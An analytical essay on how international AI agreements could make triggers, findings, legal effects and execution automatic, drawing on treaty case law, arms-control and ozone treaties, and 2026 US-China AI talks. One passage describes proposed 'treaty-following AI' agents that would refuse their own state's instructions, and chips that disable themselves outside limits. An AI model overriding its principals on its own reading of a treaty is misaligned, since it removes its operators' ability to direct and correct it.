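# Self-executing international AI agreements: what a treaty can and cannot make automatic

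## What "self-executing" means, and where AI diplomacy stands

A self-executing international agreement is one whose terms take effect without a further decision by the governments that made it. Few treaties, if any, work this way entirely, but many contain single clauses that do. For example, a limit on weapons can drop on a date that the negotiators chose years earlier. Under a procedure known as snapback, old sanctions return unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them lifted, as happened with sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

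Self-executing treaties have a new use in governing artificial intelligence. A company can train a powerful AI model in months, and a government that suspects a rival of breaking an agreement might need longer than that to gather evidence and decide how to respond. Writing the response into the treaty beforehand could save some of that time. How much it saves depends on what "self-executing" means. People use the word for three things: a treaty that judges can apply as it stands, a change in what states owe each other that needs no new decision, and a term that a machine carries out.

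The parties to a treaty are the states that have formally accepted it. A state usually becomes a party by ratifying the treaty, not just by signing it. Ratification often needs a parliament's approval. In the United States, for example, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent.

### Treaties in national courts

The legal sense of "self-executing" goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), although Chief Justice John Marshall did not use the word in his opinion. Two men claimed a tract east of the Mississippi under a Spanish grant of 1804. Spain had since ceded Florida to the United States in a treaty providing that earlier Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. Marshall had to decide whether this clause itself confirmed the grants, in which case a court could apply it like any statute, or promised that the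 United States would confirm them, in which case the courts had to wait for Congress to act. He read it as a promise. Congress had passed no law confirming this grant, so the claimants lost.

Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), Marshall changed his mind about the same article. The Supreme Court considered the Spanish text, which said the grants would *remain* ratified, and Marshall now held that the treaty had confirmed them by its own force. The domestic status of a treaty clause can depend on a verb, and on which of two official texts the judges have read.

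*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the harder and more useful case here. Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, for murder in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate informed, but they did not, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Texas courts declined, and the US Supreme Court sided with Texas six to three.

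Chief Justice John Roberts accepted, and nobody in the case disputed, that the international ruling bound the United States. But he denied that this duty had become law that an American court could enforce. The UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Roberts read that phrase much as Marshall had first read the Florida treaty, as a promise of later action by the political branches. He also held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law by memorandum, because that required an act of Congress. Congress did not pass one, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Five months later the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached its obligations by letting the execution go ahead despite the court's order forbidding it.

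So a state can acknowledge a treaty duty that its own courts will not enforce. Under international law, it still cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking the treaty. Domestic enforcement varies by country. In Britain a treaty changes people's rights only once Parliament has legislated, while the Dutch constitution lets courts apply some treaty provisions directly. The United States could therefore accept a clear international limit on AI training that an American company could, for the time being, lawfully ignore.

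### Effects between states, and effects by machine

Diplomats and arms-control specialists use "self-executing" and "automatic" differently. They mean that a provision changes the parties' rights or duties towards each other when a stated event occurs, without anyone having to negotiate or vote again. "Automatic clause" is the better name for such a provision because it doesn't suggest that courts can enforce it. If a treaty lowers a ceiling on 1 January, the lower ceiling binds the United States from that date whether or not an American judge could enforce it. A treaty can also give a foreign investor a right that courts will apply immediately, yet contain no automatic clause.

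A self-executing clause is a provision that takes effect without a fresh political decision. Governments make the decision when they ratify the treaty, and the clause holds them to it later, when they might prefer a different one. No drafting can remove their power to withdraw or cheat.

Engineers' use of the term comes from software, where a program can release a payment once a condition is met, without a clerk. Applied to treaties, it covers AI chips that stop working outside agreed limits. It also covers treaty-following AI, a proposed kind of AI agent that would refuse its own state's instructions where they breach a designated treaty. Execution by a machine is independent of the legal question, because a chip can shut down even if no treaty authorizes it, and a treaty can bind a state that has no such chip.

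### The four steps of an automatic clause

An automatic clause has four parts. The *trigger* is the event or measurement that the treaty specifies. The *finding* is someone's determination that the trigger has occurred. The *legal effect* is the change in rights or duties that the treaty attaches to the finding, and *execution* is the physical or administrative act that carries out that change.

Suppose a treaty between two states requires that if a training run on a party's territory exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP, that party must suspend the run for 60 days from the date the joint inspectorate certifies the excess. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model by gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the individual arithmetic steps in the run. They are performed by AI chips, processors that each carry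 out huge numbers of operations in parallel. The chips are housed by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling.

Suppose a company uses 500,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company gets useful work out of 40 per cent of that capacity. The total is

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second,

or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The run crosses the limit during its 58th day.

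| Step | What happens | Who could still say no |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The running total passes 10²⁷ FLOP | Nobody, once it has happened. Before then the company can stop short, or divide the work and claim that it has done two smaller runs |
| Finding | The joint inspectorate adds up the chip records and certifies the total | The host government, by holding back the records; the chief inspector, by declining to sign |
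| Legal effect | The 60-day duty to suspend begins on the date of the certificate | Nobody, under the treaty's own terms |
| Execution | A ministry orders the data centre to halt the run | The minister; a judge, if no statute supports the order; the company, if it is willing to break the law |

This clause is strict on paper, because no council meets to debate the breach and the penalty is a fixed number of days. But several people could still stop the penalty, and most of them work for the state it is supposed to restrain.

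Changing the wording also changes which step involves discretion. If the inspectorate certifies the excess by formula but the treaty says that the parties "shall consult on appropriate measures", only the finding is automatic, and the parties still have to decide how to respond. If the treaty keeps the 60 days but requires both governments to approve the certificate, the accused government can veto the finding, and the firmness of the penalty hardly matters. Calling a treaty automatic is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which steps are automatic.

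Verification, the gathering of evidence about whether parties keep to their terms, supports the finding but does not replace it. Inspectors can hold complete records for months while nobody with authority is willing to state what they show. *Medellín* matters again at execution. In the American version of this example, the 60-day duty would bind the United States from the date of the certificate, but an official would need authority under American law to send the order to the data centre. After 2008, it would be unwise to rely on a presidential memorandum for that authority.

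A designer might try to remove the minister's role by having the chips halt at the limit unless they receive a licence code. Execution would then be automatic in the engineers' sense, but the power to refuse would pass to whoever issues the codes, and a miscount would stop a compliant run before anyone had reviewed it.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

Very little in existing AI diplomacy is automatic when measured against these four steps. The most developed text is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but China took no part in negotiating it.

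The convention is binding, but it leaves most choices to each party. Parties must adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to it. The article closest to a prohibition requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government therefore sets the standard, decides whether a use breaches it, and chooses the response. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. This approach is defensible for a human-rights treaty among countries with different legal systems, but it offers almost nothing to a state worried about a rival's training run.

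The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, have held talks on AI but have no AI treaty with each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work.

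Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the technology AI.

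Neither arrangement has any means of verification or enforcement, as an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) points out. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce the risk of accidental conflict, and compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That comparison seems right, and it allows that such measures can be useful, since the United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to head off miscalculation. But states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, provides for.

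The incident channel would fail the first of the four steps. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As far as outsiders can tell, a government that has an accident with an AI model would decide for itself whether to report it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks that agreed contact points and a protocol for classifying incidents would help both sides establish facts early in a crisis. Such a protocol would also be the beginning of a trigger. Even then, one side might not answer. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

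In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to always stay under human control. At the summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

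The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Later in the interview, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which is a much narrower rule. An air-defence system that picks its own targets might break the first rule every few seconds without ever breaking the second.

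TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding may still be worth having. In 2024 the two countries affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would extend that principle to other forces. But it rests on one official's recollection, and the Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms.

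The wider political climate does not favour anything stricter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration on peace, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date for it, and it does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

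At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, expected at the G20 summit in Miami. The US and Chinese militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the slow progress partly to disagreement within the US administration.

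## Treaty terms that start, change or end without a vote

A treaty can fix in advance when its obligations begin, change and end. For example, it may enter into force once enough states have ratified it, or lapse on a date given in its last article. Most such clauses are so routine that few people think of them as automatic. They are good evidence of what governments will let happen without a further decision, because governments have accepted thousands of them and have had to live with the results.

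### The 44 states that can block the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints the list and the rule used to choose the states. Each took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. The negotiators wanted to include the states that might be able to build a bomb, because several nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while a capable rival could still test.

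The test ban treaty takes effect automatically 180 days after the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's papers, receives the last of the 44 required ratifications. After thirty years, nine are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

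The 179 states that have ratified can do very little about this. If the treaty is not in force after three years, Article XIV lets them hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but the conferences decide by consensus and cannot remove a state from the list. The clause gave India a veto even though India had opposed the treaty throughout the final negotiations and voted against it in the UN General Assembly.

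Some of the treaty's verification system operates even though the treaty is not yet in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for entry into force, told a Russian newspaper that more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories was ready (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, "It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing"). On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and even then they would need the approval of its executive council. At the time of the interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia.

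A treaty can easily fail to enter into force if many states must ratify it first, even if all of them are keen. If each of the 44 required states had an independent 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. With two required states, it would be 96 per cent. An AI treaty without the United States or China would achieve little, so it makes sense to require both, but each further required state is another government that can hold up the rest.

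### Two clauses in the naval treaty of 1936

The naval powers of the 1930s also went ahead with a treaty that one state would not join. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had capped the battleships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the London conference on a replacement. The United States, Britain and France signed the replacement that March. Two of its clauses dealt with powers outside the treaty in very different ways.

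Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (New Zealand General Assembly, 1936) lowered the maximum calibre of battleship guns from the Washington treaty's 16 inches to 14. If any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to this by 1 April 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches.

In early 1937, Britain told Japan that it was the only major naval power still opposed to the lower limit, according to a telegram from the US State Department. Japan's objection was reasonable on its own terms. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937) that Japan would not accept limits on the quality of ships without limits on their number. On 27 March the Japanese foreign minister gave Britain a final refusal, as Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in Hansard (1937). Five days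 later the limit rose to 16 inches without a conference and without anyone having to accuse Japan of anything.

The United States had to choose guns for two battleships under construction, so in June it asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan to keep voluntarily to the lower limit of 14 inches. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* explains that this limit had never taken effect because its condition had not been met. The Otago Daily Times' *GUN CALIBRES* (1937) reported that Japan would refuse again. The Americans fitted 16-inch guns. Britain had already designed its five King George V-class battleships around 14-inch guns and fought the Second World War with them. The clause had raised the limit for every country on the same day, but a country that had planned for the lower limit couldn't change its ships that quickly.

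The second clause, Article 25, was known as the escalator. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits, any party could exceed the limits itself, to the extent it considered necessary for its national security. It had to notify the others of what it planned and why, and they had to consult. Three months after the first notification, each party was free to depart from the limits unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

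An earlier escalator clause in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 left even more to the discretion of the state invoking it. When Japan used the clause to keep old submarines, the US State Department accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of what its security required.

The 1936 version required evidence about Japanese dockyards. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan what it was building, but Japan refused to say. On 8 March, Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an offending ship, and President Franklin Roosevelt wrote "OK" in the margin.

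Hull would have preferred to use Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances, although its wording only let a party change its building programme for the year. He gave way, and in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he proposed stating in the notice that Japan's refusal to provide information left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports that it was building outside the limits. Britain gave much the same reasoning in its notice, which the Waikato Times summarised in *NAVY STRENGTH* (1938). France said it would not invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit.

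Three months of talks followed, and on 30 June the three governments signed a protocol raising the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower figure but that this was the lowest the governments could agree on (Hansard, 1938). The gun limit stayed at 16 inches. Hull had wanted no upper limit on ships or guns, so the consultation did affect the outcome.

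The reports about Japan were true. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The parties had reached a correct finding on thin evidence, then chose a new limit far below the size of the ship that worried them.

The two clauses differ mainly in their triggers. The gun clause depended on whether a state had sent a document by a certain date, which any foreign ministry could check in its own files. The escalator depended on a fact that a hostile navy was hiding, so each government had to decide what it believed and then how far to depart from the treaty limits. Only the three-month period was automatic. An AI treaty could easily copy the gun clause by raising the limit on training runs to a stated figure if a named state has not joined by 1 January. A clause triggered by a secret training run in a country outside the treaty would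 work like the escalator, and its drafters should expect governments to argue about evidence, as Hull did.

### Tightening by majority

Both naval clauses loosened limits, whereas the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has a procedure for tightening them. Its parties can agree an "adjustment" that brings forward the phase-out of a chemical already on the list. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the others. Six months after the treaty's depositary sends out the notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

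An adjustment does not need each state's individual consent, but it is not strictly automatic, because the parties still meet and decide. The original treaty only required countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but a 1990 adjustment required developed countries to end it by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though a reluctant government bargains differently when it knows that the others could outvote it.

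The United States also dealt in advance with the problem that later decided *Medellín*. In 1990, Congress instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out whenever the Protocol's schedule became faster. The agency therefore had authority to carry out such an adjustment when it arrived. Congress could do the same for an AI treaty by writing a statute that refers to the treaty's current limit instead of a fixed number.

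The voting rule is harder to copy. The chemical industry was developing substitutes, and the parties had agreed to narrow limits on what a majority could change. The United States and China seem unlikely to let other states vote to lower their limits on AI training. A rule requiring both to be in the majority would be more acceptable, but it would give each a veto over any tightening.

### Expiry, withdrawal and suspension

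The simplest way to make a treaty end automatically is to give it an expiry date. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. When it expired on 5 February 2026, neither government had to find a breach or give a reason. Because no further extension was possible, keeping the limits legally in force would have required a new treaty.

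Many treaties have no end date but let states leave. Arms control treaties, including the CTBT, usually allow a party to withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The word "decides" leaves that judgment to the withdrawing state, though it must explain the events and give notice, six months in the CTBT's case. In December 2001 the United States gave notice under a similar clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the treaty ended six months later.

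How a state's withdrawal affects the other parties depends on the treaty. Japan's notice in 1934 ended the Washington treaty for all five powers, because under its terms one notice was enough. A withdrawal from the CTBT would leave the other parties with their obligations. The strictest terms are in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no state with nuclear weapons has joined. It requires twelve months' notice and keeps a departing state bound for as long as that state is at war.

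Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of nine agreements, from the Washington treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreements provide for expiry or early withdrawal by a state, but none names criteria that would end the treaty outright once met, such as evidence that it had achieved its purpose.

Where a treaty is silent, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies general rules. The United States has never ratified this 1969 agreement, but it accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states through their established practice. Articles 54 to 62 cover endings and suspensions:

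| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 54 | A treaty can end, or a party can leave, as the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties |
| 55 | A treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number that brought it into force |
| 56 | If a treaty has no exit clause, parties cannot leave unless they intended to allow it or its nature implies it; a party that can leave must give twelve months' notice |
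| 57 | Parties can suspend a treaty as it provides or if all of them consent |
| 58 | Some parties can suspend a treaty among themselves, within limits that protect the others |
| 59 | A later treaty between the same parties can replace an earlier one |
| 60 | A serious ("material") breach can entitle the other parties to end or suspend the treaty |
| 61 | A party can leave if something indispensable to performing the treaty has been permanently destroyed |
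| 62 | A party can leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, on narrow conditions |

None of the rules on breach or changed circumstances takes effect automatically. Under Article 60, the other side may invoke a breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, and the accused state can dispute it. If a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others can suspend its own obligations. Breaching an AI limit would probably qualify, since no party would want to keep to the limit while a rival trained a larger model.

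New START stayed legally in force for its last three years, but most of its verification had stopped. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin accused the United States of failing to comply and announced that Russia would suspend its participation while keeping to the numerical limits. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for one side to suspend it. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld some of its own data in response. No court or council had authority to settle the dispute. Inspections, which the two sides had paused in 2020 because of the pandemic, never resumed.

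I doubt that Article 62 would apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties, as Finke suggests it might. The change has to be one that the parties did not foresee, and any government negotiating an AI limit would worry about outsiders from the first day. In 1997, the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this ground to leave a 1977 dam treaty with Czechoslovakia, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. A party that wants to be able to leave when an outsider catches up should get that right written into the treaty.

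### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea has tested the withdrawal formula more than any other state. In 1985 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has the usual supreme-interests clause, which requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. After talks with the United States, it announced on 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, that it was suspending its withdrawal.

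On 10 January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, North Korea declared that the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice was over. It argued that 89 days of the notice period had already run in 1993, so it needed only one more and would be out of the treaty the next day. Other governments replied that the old notice had lapsed and that North Korea had to start again. The treaty has no rule on pausing a notice, so even counting the 90 days, which should be the most mechanical part of the clause, led to a legal dispute.

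A new three-month notice period would have ended in April 2003 anyway. The larger disagreement is over whether a state can use the withdrawal clause to escape obligations it is already breaking. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States still considers North Korea in violation. The NPT has no body with the power to decide. For years, the chairs of its meetings avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate themselves, so that they neither seated the country nor declared that it had left.

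North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the NPT, and ordered it to comply with the obligations of an NPT party whether or not it was one. That order created a new duty under the UN Charter and required a vote, in which China and Russia joined the other Council members in favor. North Korea went on to carry out five more tests. The treaty's withdrawal clause had given other governments at most three months to persuade North Korea to stay. After that, they had to rely on the political decisions that automatic clauses are supposed to replace.

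### Why limits loosen more easily than they tighten

The 1936 treaty is unusually clear about which changes governments will accept in advance. Under the escalator, a party could exceed the limits three months after giving notice. A party at war could suspend its obligations at once, but the parties would have to consult after the war about when to restore them. Article 28 provided only for a possible conference in 1941 on reducing the size of battleships or guns. The signatories were so wary that they added an article denying that any provision set a precedent.

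One reason is that loosening a limit on AI training needs no enforcement. If the limit rises, a government that prefers the lower one can keep to it, and a company that wants to train a larger model will do so unprompted. If the limit falls, someone has to stop work that was lawful the day before, probably against the wishes of the people who paid for it. A government that agrees to this in advance also has to trust that its rivals will stop at the same time.

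Clauses that loosen limits also make treaties easier to sign. Under the escalator clause, the United States and Britain would not have to face larger Japanese ships with smaller ones. Without such protection, they might have refused any limit. A clause that tightens limits after a rival's breach has the opposite effect, because it could leave the complying party more restricted just as the rival pulls ahead.

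Governments accept limits that tighten automatically if they know exactly what they will give up and when. New START gave both sides seven years to meet its limits, and the Montreal Protocol sets dates for its phase-outs. Governments rarely accept tightening that depends on a future fact if they can't estimate what they would have to give up.

A fixed limit on computing power becomes looser over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If this efficiency doubled every year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would, after five years, allow a model that would have needed 32 times that much computation at the start. To hold capabilities at the original level, the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doing this without a vote would require a clause that lowers the cap automatically, which is the type of clause that governments resist most.

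### How an AI limit might end

Most proposals to limit AI development treat the limit as temporary but give little detail about what would lift it. Finke tries to fill this gap for an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. The conditions for raising the cap are called "relaxation conditions". Finke assumes that parties can't switch off each other's chips and that the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, so it is easy to imagine a party choosing to leave.

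It judges possible conditions by four standards. *Accuracy* means that the condition is met only when the risks have really been addressed, even if companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that governments keep enough freedom to change course, without which they are more likely to cheat. *Precedent* means that similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. Finke's ratings include these:

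| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

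Every condition for ending the cap has drawbacks. A date is easy to check, but companies can spend the last year building data centres to use when the cap ends. An absence of incidents is weak evidence about models more powerful than any the agreement allowed, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. Progress in safety research is closest to what governments care about, but to use it they would have to appoint experts and accept their answer, or specify which technical results would be enough, and researchers do not agree on those.

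Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, which is a sensible order for governments that intend to make the decision themselves. For an automatic clause, I would put verifiability first. If nobody can say for certain whether a condition has been met, someone will have to decide, and the clause will only have shifted the political argument from the limit to whether the condition has been met.

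The recommended compromise is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its terms. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption, and would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or terminate it. A party could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

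The agreement is weakest at the end of its fifth year. If the parties have not agreed on the conditions or an extension by then, it presumably expires, because five years is its stated length. A government that wants to be free of the cap therefore need only refuse both until then. The negotiators could instead keep the cap in place until the parties accept conditions for raising it, but a government that feared being trapped might not sign. Finke's version is easier to agree to for the same reason that the escalator was.

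The four-month notice period is based on construction times. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has been well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap, and starts building a data centre for them. Parties to the agreement should be able to leave before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a data centre drawing a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes 12 months, but the quickest build of any leading AI data centre so far took about four. With a longer notice period, a party could still be bound by the cap when the outsider began training. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties' notice periods, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites.

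The calculation assumes that parties cannot anticipate the outsider and that construction does not get faster. It also considers notice mainly from the side of the party that wants to leave, but notice warns the other parties too. The 500,000-chip company in the earlier example needed 58 days to pass 10²⁷ FLOP. If its government gave four months' notice and kept to the cap until the end, the other parties would have about 178 days to negotiate or prepare their own runs before a lawful run crossed the old limit. If the government cheated during the notice period, the other parties could have less than two months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That seems right in principle, though the United States and China might each want a clause as protection against the other.

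### Whether a duty survives a party's exit

A party can also avoid a penalty by leaving the treaty. In the earlier example, a party that exceeded the training limit had to suspend the run for 60 days from the date of the inspectors' certificate. Suppose the treaty also lets parties withdraw with 120 days' notice. If the government gives notice the day after the certificate is issued, it still serves the full suspension, which ends long before the withdrawal takes effect. But if it has already given notice and the inspectors certify the breach on day 100 of the notice period, only 20 days of the suspension fall within its membership, which raises the question of whether it owes the other 40.

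The default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention is ambiguous here. Withdrawal releases a state from any obligation "further to perform the treaty", but it does not affect obligations created through the treaty's execution before the exit. The government would argue that keeping the computers idle for 40 more days is further performance, while the other parties would argue that the certificate had already created the whole duty. Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so the drafters can remove the ambiguity with one sentence stating that a suspension certified before a party's exit runs its full length.

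Clauses that keep duties in force after a state withdraws have worked in other fields. The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, and in 2022 arbitrators ordered it to compensate a British oil company for refusing a drilling permit, although a review panel later annulled the award because of a problem with one of the arbitrators. An investor with a valid award can ask courts in other countries to seize the losing state's assets. But keeping a training run suspended would depend on the departing state's own officials, because the run is in that state's territory. Inspectors could also lose their right to be there, as under the NPT, where IAEA safeguards agreements normally last only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. An AI agreement would need to extend inspection rights for as long as the surviving duty, or the other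 parties would have no way of knowing whether the computers had been switched back on.

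## Procedures that go ahead unless they are voted down

Inspectors who suspect a breach usually need enough members of a council to vote for an inspection, and the accused government often has allies on the council. Some treaties reduce this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

Suppose one member of a 51-member council accuses another and requests an inspection, and neither may vote on it. Of the other 49 members, 18 support the inspection, 21 oppose it and 10 abstain. The inspection does not happen if the treaty requires 26 votes to begin it, but it goes ahead if the treaty requires 26 votes to stop it, even though more members oppose it than support it. Both results would be the same if the treaty required 39 votes instead of 26.

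The default outcome can matter more than the size of the majority required, because abstentions help whichever side the default favours, and many governments would rather abstain when one powerful state accuses another. UN sanctions on Iran were likewise set to snap back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

### The rules in four agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a *challenge inspection* of any site on the other's territory, including undeclared sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team unless its Executive Council votes to stop the inspection. Article IX, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the Council 12 hours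 to do so and requires three-quarters of all its members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calculates that a requesting state needs 11 members on its side. But Article IX bars the requesting and accused states from voting, so if both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine other members abstain or vote against stopping it.

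Only the inspection goes ahead unless it is voted down. After the inspectors report, the Council decides by an ordinary vote whether the state broke the convention and what to do about it.

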